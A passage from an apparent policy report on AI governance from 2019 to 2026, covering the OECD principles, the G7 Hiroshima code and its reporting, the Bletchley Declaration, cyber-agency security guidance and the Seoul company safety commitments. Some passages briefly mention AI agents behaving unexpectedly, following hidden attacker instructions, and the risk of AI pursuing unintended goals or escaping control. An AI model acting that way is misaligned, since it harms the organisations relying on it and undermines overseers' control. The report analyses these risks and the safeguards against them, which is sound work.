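A readiness assessment is useful because many governments lack the means to apply norms, a problem Chayes and Chayes describe for treaties. It also gives a country a baseline, which the UN cyber norms never had. But an assessment only identifies gaps. If it shows that a ministry has nobody who can evaluate an AI system, the ministry still has to hire and pay someone, and only a second assessment would show whether it had.

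### What countries did with the principles

Few governments have joined the OECD Principles since May 2019, when there were 42 adherents. The OECD now counts 47. The European Commission decided to add the EU itself in 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* says that by May 2023, governments had reported over 1,000 initiatives in more than 70 jurisdictions to the OECD's database. The OECD describes these initiatives as following its principles. However, governments report their own policies, and the total does not separate countries that the OECD persuaded to write an AI strategy from those that would have written one anyway.

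The best evidence of the OECD's influence is the spread of its definition of an AI system. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. It now describes a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software that only carries out steps a programmer wrote. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators were then finishing, defines AI systems in nearly the same words. The OECD reports that the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance.

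Legislators had a practical reason to copy the OECD's definition. Every law on AI needs one, and a company that sells in several countries would prefer to work out only once whether its product counts. This is a coordination game like the one about test formats, so the definition's success is weak evidence of whether the same governments will accept a burdensome duty. Its success does fit the argument, reported by Finnemore and Sikkink, that specific norms spread better than vague ones. The influence of the OECD's values is much harder to trace, because a law that requires fairness or safety may not have drawn on them at all.

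### The turn to frontier models in 2023

The 2019 principles apply equally to a bank's loan-scoring program and to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, governments became more concerned about the few companies training general-purpose models, whose abilities their developers could not fully predict. In May 2023, G7 leaders meeting in Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI. On 30 October they agreed on a code addressed directly to developers, so that a company could follow it whether or not its government had passed a law.

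The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance for those building the most advanced systems. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, gives a short list of its eleven actions. They fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Actions for the developer |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risk | Identify risks before and during release; monitor for vulnerabilities afterwards |
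| Telling others | Report publicly on systems; share information with other organisations; adopt policies for governance and risk management |
| Protecting systems, data and users | Apply security controls; mark AI-generated content so that people can tell where it came from; safeguard the data that goes into models |
| Wider contributions | Fund safety research; apply AI to global challenges; help develop technical standards |

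An outsider can easily check some of these, such as whether a company published a report on its new model. It is much harder to tell whether the company's security controls would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model's weights, and the code does not define a sufficient level of protection. The code also sets no threshold for dangerous capability, so each developer decides when a risk is too high. The actions in the last row are worthwhile, but a company could do all of them and still release an unsafe model.

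The code also required fairly little of the governments behind it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024) argue in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that it aligned closely with the G7 members' own policies, which they regard as a promising sign of agreement. Downs and colleagues would probably call the code shallow cooperation, since the members had mostly written down what they already favoured.

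### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after the G7 published its code, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia also signed, which gave the declaration a much wider reach than the G7's code.

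The signatories said the danger from frontier models came mainly from deliberate misuse and from humans losing control of systems that do not do what people intend. They were especially worried about cyber security, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation. They accepted that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The OECD Principles are less specific about what might go wrong.

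The signatories were much less specific about what anyone should do. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* affirms that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. It encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. The signatories did not name a test, threshold, deadline or inspector, or agree on what a government should do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The declaration also leaves out military AI and whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. The governments promised mainly to study shared risks, develop their own policies and meet again. They also backed joint scientific work, which led to the International AI Safety Report.

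The wording of the Bletchley Declaration reflects what was needed for both the United States and China to sign it. The OECD and G7 texts both refer to democratic values, whereas the declaration mentions human rights but not democracy. It accepts that countries' approaches may differ and that they may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws. Its strongest sentence is about companies but does not name any. China could sign without accepting American views on regulation, and the United States could sign without giving China any right to ask about American models. Either government could also say that it was already doing what the declaration required.

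A second statement from the same summit went further but had fewer backers, naming about a third of the countries that had agreed on the risks. On 2 November, ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies discussed testing new models with government involvement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not among the governments listed, but the British hosts decided who attended the session, so its absence does not prove that it refused.

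CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, written shortly after the summit, called China's inclusion a boon and said the broader declaration gave the two sides a common language for discussing shared interests. That seems a fair description. The declaration established that the two governments recognised some of the same dangers, which is useful to know before a negotiation, but the signatures alone were very weak evidence of changed practice. The companies' testing promises and the joint security guidelines that national cyber agencies published later that month were easier to act on.

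### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

Companies report against the G7 code, but governments have not reported against the Bletchley Declaration in any common format. In March 2024 the G7 decided it wanted a way to monitor the code and turned to the OECD. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes the trial that followed. By CAIDP's count, twenty organisations from ten countries took part. The OECD opened the finished reporting framework to all eligible organisations in February 2025.

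A company files a report by answering 39 questions, and the OECD publishes the questions and answers. The questions are divided into seven sections: finding and evaluating risks, managing risks and information security, public reporting on models, internal governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. Companies may choose whether to write about particular models or the whole organisation, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent review from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

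The OECD lists 25 reports from the first round and 35 from 2026, as of 30 November. By country, they break down as follows:

| Country | First round, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| All others | 7 | 6 |

Most of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of a revised questionnaire in Paris that May. The number of American reports stayed the same. Japan, which started the process, supplied the most reports in the first round. A government with prestige at stake in a voluntary scheme can evidently persuade its companies to join.

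The filers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which filed in both rounds, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, a Korean preparatory school and several small consultancies. Nine of the first 25, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again by the end of November, although the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a report at least every twelve months. At the Paris launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to use the new version. Six months later, about 20 of them had done so. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not, but they may still file because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

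Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and every Chinese developer are missing from both rounds, even though Meta and Mistral AI helped to design the questionnaire (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*). The Chinese companies are not eligible to file. An organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments now merged with the OECD's AI work) or a country that adheres to the OECD Principles, and China is none of these. The G7's reporting system for frontier AI therefore excludes the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models.

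### What the reports contain

In the first twenty reports, summarised in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many organisations say they attack their own systems to find weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. Developers of highly capable models say they have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Watermarks and similar tools remain rare outside a few large companies. Someone comparing suppliers could learn from the reports which ones have considered a given risk at all.

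Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports and found most of the answers high-level and hard to verify. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. They are difficult to compare because thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten described both company-wide practice and particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly distinguish measures already in use from those they were planning or trying out. They described red teaming but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Some of the largest model developers gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on links to their own documents, which they can change or take down.

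The questions were partly at fault. Many asked whether an organisation did something, so a company could say that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data. Version 2.0 has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and covers AI agents, which should make the answers easier to compare. But Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?*, an MIT FutureTech study of company disclosures, that the new version still has no question about which risks a company faces. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether the safeguards fit the risks.

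OECD staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but the OECD states that they "will not assess or verify the substance" of the answers. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report. Someone outside the OECD would normally have to discover the discrepancy first, and the company's own employees are best placed to do so.

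Filing has probably changed some practices inside companies. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 filers, and many said that preparing the report had made departments coordinate and clarify who was responsible for what. Some companies had to gather new information, while others mostly rearranged what they had already published. These are the companies' own accounts, and the other eight filers did not take part, so the average effect may be smaller. Companies also emphasise European legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, according to a journalist's reading of the first results, *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025). If a company manages risk because EU law requires it, filing a report with the OECD did not cause it to do so.

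### Whether vague wording was a price worth paying

Supporters of these texts argue that precise ones would have had far fewer signatures. A policymaker familiar with international talks on AI told CSIS in 2023 that binding international rules were unlikely soon. The G7 code was meant to supply basic principles and a shared vocabulary for more ambitious proposals, first among allies and later among a broader group. Some of that has happened. In 2024 Japan launched a group of countries that support the Hiroshima process, and it had 66 members by March 2026, according to CAIDP. The general duty to manage risk in the 2019 principles became a code for developers in 2023 and a questionnaire in 2025. Vague wording also makes a text easier to apply to new technology. Some of the filers told Ema and colleagues that the loose definition of an "advanced AI system" had allowed the framework to cover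 AI agents and improved small models without a new negotiation.

Critics reply that nobody can check whether a signatory has kept its commitments. A bank supervisor could tell from the accounts whether a bank had met Basel's 8% ratio, but nobody can say what evidence would show that a developer had broken the Bletchley signatories' expectation of "appropriate measures". How careful a company is therefore does not affect its reputation. Bogen and colleagues see the same problem in the Hiroshima reports, where a company with strong practices has less reason to file if readers cannot tell it apart from its rivals. CAIDP welcomed the reports as a step forward, but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and asked them for enforceable rules.

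Vagueness is easiest to justify in the Bletchley declaration, because China and the United States had to agree on it. It is harder to justify in the Hiroshima code, which was written by seven allied democracies that could surely have agreed to ask for the date and result of each safety test. But in 2023 there was little agreement about which tests mattered, and the G7 needed companies to volunteer. When Ema and colleagues showed filers a sample ranking of their reports, some objected strongly, and the OECD has since reported broad agreement that reporting should not become a competition. The G7 therefore had to accept some vagueness to get companies to take part, and Meta and xAI still did not.

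Climate reporting offers some support to both sides. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, until a common framework in 2017 gave regulators something to build on. They also cite a study which found that after the United Kingdom made reporting compulsory for listed companies, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers.

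AI disclosure is still at an early stage by that standard. In the documents they examined, Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest listed companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI in their wider sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample left out several leading developers that were not publicly traded, and a company may manage a risk without disclosing it. Even so, the Bletchley signatories had named loss of control among their main concerns more than two years earlier.

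The G7 could make the Hiroshima reports more useful without a treaty. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies separate what they do now from what they plan, add quantitative measures, and disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, when, and with what findings. They also suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts. This would give companies a commercial reason to file reports and government buyers a reason to read them.

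## 2023 to 2026: joint security guidance from national cyber agencies

Less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, cyber agencies from 18 countries endorsed the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The NCSC led the work with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American government's civilian cyber agency. The Bletchley Declaration says that frontier developers have a strong responsibility for safety, while the guidelines give engineers practical steps, such as scanning a downloaded model before opening it.

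Security guidance is easy to sign because, unlike a diplomatic declaration, it doesn't ask signatories for even a loose commitment. Technical staff write it for people who build and run systems, and an agency that co-signs it is telling organisations in its own country that the advice is sound. Agencies from Chile, Nigeria, Israel and Singapore co-signed alongside those of the G7, but China, India and Brazil, which had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not take part. Seventeen companies and research bodies contributed, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

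### The four stages

The guidelines cover an AI system's design, development, deployment and operation. At the design stage, the agencies advise developers to treat third-party models as untrusted code. A file of model weights can carry hidden commands that run when a program loads it, so engineers should scan the file and open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a malicious program can do little damage.

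During development, a team should track its models, data and prompts, record each version, and be able to restore a known good one. If an attacker tampers with a model, the team can then go back to an earlier copy instead of guessing what has changed.

The agencies want developers to calculate a cryptographic hash of a model's files before deployment and share it. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different string. A customer who repeats the calculation and gets the same result knows the file is the one the developer hashed. The hash gives no protection if someone had already poisoned the training data. The agencies also want suppliers to give customers, at no extra charge, good audit logs that record what a system and its users did.

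The agencies advise operators to log the prompts and other inputs a running system receives, within the limits of privacy law, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. They also advise treating a major update as a new version and testing it again, because altering the data or prompts can change how the system behaves.

Under the guidelines, developers should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", but they choose the tests. The agencies also put tests for safety and fairness outside the scope of the guidelines.

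SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security precepts. That is largely true, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a text that so many agencies and companies could accept. But it is a weaker criticism of guidance than of a treaty, because old advice can still help a team that has never applied it, and the agencies said they were worried that fast-moving AI teams leave security until later.

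### Later documents and their co-signers

The agencies then issued guidance on narrower subjects, usually with fewer co-signers. Most of the later documents came from agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Date | Subject | Countries whose agencies signed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Developing AI systems | 18 |
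| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems | Five Eyes |
| May 2025 | Data security | Five Eyes except Canada |
| December 2025 | AI in industrial systems | Five Eyes, Germany and the Netherlands |
| May 2026 | AI agents | Five Eyes |

The 2024 document was for organisations that run models built by someone else, and it gave more detail on protecting weights, such as keeping them in isolated storage. The 2025 advice on data covered how to trace where training data came from and how to use digital signatures to detect tampering. The document on industrial systems, such as those that run power stations and water plants, dealt with equipment that can injure people when it fails. It advised operators to keep humans responsible for decisions and to have a safe fallback if the AI goes wrong.

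An AI agent is a system that takes actions on its own, such as sending emails or changing files. The guidance on agents runs to 30 pages and is the first that the Five Eyes agencies have written specifically about them, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks, as A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* notes. In a passage quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, they also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency.

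The guidance on AI agents brought the cyber agencies closer to AI safety. The 2023 guidelines were mainly about attackers, but the guidance on agents also covers risks from the agents' own behaviour, according to NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber agency. A company that limits what an agent can do to its files is protected whether the agent is following a hacker's hidden instructions or has made a mistake.

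In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning about frontier AI that was closer to a declaration than to guidance. They said that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The advice in the 2023 guidelines took about two years to reach a European Standard. Basic controls such as logs and restricted permissions should stay useful longer than a description of the latest attacks, but a standard that takes that long to write will probably miss some new threats.

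CISA has signed every document in the table, but its role has varied. It led the 2023 guidelines with the NCSC, while the US National Security Agency (NSA) led the guidance on deployment and data. CISA and Australia's cyber agency led the work on industrial systems. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, yet CISA (2026) still announced the guidance on agents as its own joint publication. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's notice, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, names the Australian agency first and lists CISA among the partners. The order of names is weak evidence of who drafted the guidance, but CISA clearly remains a co-author and is no longer always the main one.

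### From advice to something a buyer can demand

A buyer cannot easily put the 2023 guidelines into a contract because they describe good practice in general terms and often leave unclear which company in a supply chain should do what. The British government's voluntary code dealt with both problems. DSIT based its draft on the guidelines, as its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* explains, and assigned each task to a developer, a system operator (the organisation that puts the AI into use) or a data custodian.

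DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also follows the vocabulary of standards, using "shall" for requirements of the code and "should" for recommendations. The advice to share hashes became a requirement that developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others, which an auditor can check by asking for the hashes.

The consultation on the draft drew 123 responses, five of them from governments, according to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. Eighty per cent of respondents supported the plan and 11% opposed it. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures are weak evidence of how many companies would follow the code.

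ETSI's technical specification followed in April 2025, and the European Standard that December kept nearly all of the British wording. Under the adoption timetable, national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Estonian and Slovenian editions therefore followed routinely from the European vote and are not strong evidence of local enthusiasm.

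The standard gives buyers a single reference, EN 304 223, to cite in a tender. ETSI has a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms, so a buyer can ask for an assessment instead of accepting the supplier's word. The standard requires system operators to log what users and the system do, but it omits the 2023 recommendation that customers get logs free of charge.

Buyers can also ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which it manages AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An independent certification body can then inspect the organisation and issue a certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January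 2025.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is appealing in large part because a purchasing department can easily check it. It shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but a company with a good process can still sell an insecure product. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's services. A careful buyer would read its scope and ask separately for evidence of the product's security, for which EN 304 223 is better suited.

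### A hospital's contract

Suppose a hospital in Tallinn wants to buy an AI service that drafts discharge letters from patients' notes. Estonia co-signed the 2023 guidelines. The hospital's security officer worries that an attacker could make the system reveal or alter records, and wants to be able to investigate if that happens.

The officer starts with the advice on free audit logs and then looks for the matching provisions in EN 304 223. System operators must log system and user actions. Operators and developers should also help users during a security incident, following a process set out in the contract. The hospital counts as a system operator because it puts the AI into use. The supplier may count as one too, because the definition includes companies that deploy AI for others under contract. Unless the contract specifies who keeps the logs, each could assume the other is doing it.

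The hospital could then require the supplier to log every user request and every change the system makes to a record, keep the logs for twelve months, and hand them over within 24 hours of being asked, at no extra charge. The hospital must set both time limits itself, because neither the guidelines nor the standard specifies them. The contract should also restrict who can read the logs, which will contain medical information.

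The contract legally binds this supplier to the guideline, which remains voluntary for everyone else. The hospital can test the logging term before paying. Staff create a fictitious patient, ask the service for a letter, and then request the log. If the log is missing or incomplete, the hospital can refuse to accept the service. If the supplier stops providing logs a year later, the hospital can seek whatever remedy the contract allows, in court if necessary.

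The supplier probably rents its model and servers from larger companies, so it needs similar terms from them. EN 304 223 recommends that contracts with cloud providers support compliance with the standard's infrastructure requirements. A single hospital has little power to change a large cloud company's terms, which is a good reason for hospitals to buy together or use the same clauses. HTN reports that the National Health Service in England has a security charter for suppliers and has written to them about plans for more direct engagement. The American Hospital Association posted the NCSC guidelines on its website within days of their release, but this does not show that any hospital put them into a contract.

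### What is known about use

Nobody has published a count of the organisations, including government agencies, that follow the 2023 guidelines or EN 304 223, or measured whether either has reduced successful attacks. The closest evidence comes from two British surveys of security practices in general.

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) is based on telephone interviews in January and February 2024, soon after the guidelines came out, with 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 already using it, 40% said they had security practices specifically for AI, 47% said they had none and 13% were unsure. Among businesses that had or planned such practices, 29% could not say what they were. Only 3% of the businesses called completed an interview, and the sample had too many large and medium-sized firms to represent British business as a whole.

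The researchers also asked what security features businesses expected AI companies to build into their products. Thirty-nine per cent expected nothing specific and another 33% did not know. Guidance is unlikely to spread through purchasing if most buyers don't know what to ask for.

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) used a random sample of 2,112 businesses, interviewed between August and December 2025. About 31% were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those, or roughly 7% of all businesses, had practices to manage its security risks. The fall from 40% in an earlier survey to 24% does not mean that practice got worse, because the later survey had a more representative sample and included firms that were only considering AI.

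The survey asked about similar government schemes but not about the AI code. About 58% of businesses recognised at least one scheme, and 38% of those, or about 22% of all businesses, said they had changed something as a result. Another 46% of those that recognised a scheme had done nothing. These figures are self-reported, and some firms would probably have made the changes anyway.

Critics of voluntary guidance argue that it mostly reaches organisations that are already careful. The survey gives them some support:

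| Share of businesses | 1–9 staff | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice | 21% | 23% | 29% | 51% |
| Had reviewed security risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic security controls, and the Software Security Code is a voluntary code for companies that make or sell software. Large firms were much more likely to know of both and to check their suppliers. In the 2024 survey, 87% of businesses with AI-specific practices also had a formal security policy, compared with 72% of the whole sample. Size may explain part of the gap, since large firms tend to have more policies and practices of all kinds, but the pattern is what the critics would predict.

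Guidance can protect people who never read it. The agencies ask suppliers to make the safest settings the default and to take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. In the 2024 survey, buying ready-made products was the most common way to adopt each type of AI. If a supplier improves a product because one customer insists, a small firm that buys the same product may also benefit.

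Cyber Essentials offers some evidence that businesses seek security certification when customers demand it. The share of large businesses requiring the certificate of their suppliers rose from 10% to 26% in a year, while the share of small businesses holding it rose from 5% to 12%. One small technology firm told interviewers it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". Customer demand was not the only reason, since other organisations wanted the certificate for cheaper insurance. The survey excluded public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it does not cover public hospitals.

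This route is weakest for open-weight models. A firm that downloads one for free may have no supplier to negotiate with, and DSIT acknowledges that some of the code's provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models. Under EN 304 223, a system operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risks and add its own protections. Small firms, which are the least likely to have heard of the guidance, would have to do this work themselves.

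## 2024 to 2026: the Seoul company commitments and whether they were kept

Companies never promised to follow the cyber agencies' guidance. In May 2024, however, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

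Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Just before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the total to twenty.

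There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep the Seoul commitments. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

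### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists three outcomes. The first is that companies find, assess and manage the severe risks of their frontier models. Each company must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. The second is accountability, which means giving named people the responsibility and resources to carry out the commitments. The third is transparency. Companies report publicly on what they have done, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

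The strongest promise, listed under the first outcome, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot bring the risks below its thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but did not appoint anyone to do so. They kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they published the changes and their reasons.

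### A safety framework from Abu Dhabi

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, published one of the more detailed frameworks. It starts with two dangerous capabilities, helping with biological weapons and with cyber attacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, quotes the definitions. A model would reach the biological threshold if it let someone with only introductory experience of biology develop a weapon, or if it helped to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.

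G42 says it will test its models for these capabilities and try to elicit their full abilities, so that the results don't understate the danger. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger protection against theft of its weights and against misuse once deployed. If those protections aren't ready, G42 has committed to halt deployment and, in some conditions, development. Most frameworks are built around this sequence of threshold, test, safeguard and halt.

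The rest of the document covers oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes a governance board made up of G42's general counsel and three officers responsible for AI or technology risk. The board receives test results at least every six months. G42 also promises a yearly external audit, a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, and more detailed information for the UAE government than for the public.

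G42's framework has gaps. METR lists no threshold in it for loss of control, one of the main worries at Bletchley, and G42 will ask outside experts about its tests and safeguards only "as deemed appropriate". SaferAI, the French nonprofit where Stelling and her colleagues did their study, helped G42 write the document. This is a small example of capacity building, since a company with less experience of frontier safety got outside help to apply the norm.

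### Who had published

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies when the deadline passed in February 2025. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, divides those ten into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. The Midas Project gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. It thought even the companies that had kept their promises had set vague thresholds that left out some risks.

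Several companies missed the deadline but published a safety framework later. The table shows where all twenty signatories stood in December 2025, based on Stelling and colleagues and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Based in | Published a framework for severe risks | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
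| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a published framework for severe AI risks.

It is hard to say how many of the twelve frameworks exist because of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had published its first in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, eight months before it promised to publish one. Its promise was the kind of commitment Downs and colleagues warned about, in which a party promises what it already does. But METR's first review of these policies, in August 2024, covered three, and its December 2025 review covered twelve. The Seoul deadline probably accounts for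 some of that growth, particularly among companies such as Naver and G42 that were under less pressure from American researchers and journalists.

### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. They gave each company a mark from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with a quotation and a reason. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

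| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The scores are very low, but the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. A more useful comparison is with what AI companies already do. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is wider in governance, at 75% against a median of 20%. Risk committees and internal audits are already established practices, so most companies could improve this part of their frameworks quickly if they wanted to.

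All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still score only 39% on risk analysis as a whole. No company had a proper process for discovering kinds of danger not already on its list. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

These are one organisation's judgements, made using a benchmark that one of the co-authors had helped to develop. G42's third place calls for particular caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as the study discloses. G42 scores well mostly because it promises a risk committee and outside audits. Anyone can confirm that these promises are in the framework, but its text doesn't show whether G42 has kept them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier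 to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

### Whether companies follow them

xAI provides the clearest case of a company not doing what it wrote. It had promised to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's abilities and tests. Its draft framework from that February had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above them, Stelling and colleagues report, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August. That doesn't prove xAI removed them because of Grok 4, and the earlier text was only a draft. Still, a threshold is not much use if a company can drop it in the month after a model crosses it.

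Usually there is less evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies kept an earlier set of commitments, which companies began making to the Biden administration in July 2023. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words, and looked for public evidence from each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%.

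The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential attackers. The zeros therefore don't show how well these companies protect their weights, and the White House had set up no way of finding out. This 54% is also not comparable with the 18% median for the Seoul frameworks, because Wang and colleagues gave full marks for adequate evidence that a company had done something, while SaferAI graded how well a document described it.

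The newest assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers both companies' documents and their conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The highest overall grade was a C+.

| Company | Based in | Signed at Seoul | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | B- | C+ |
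| OpenAI | United States | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | Yes, through Google | C | C |
| Meta | United States | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | Yes | D- | D- |
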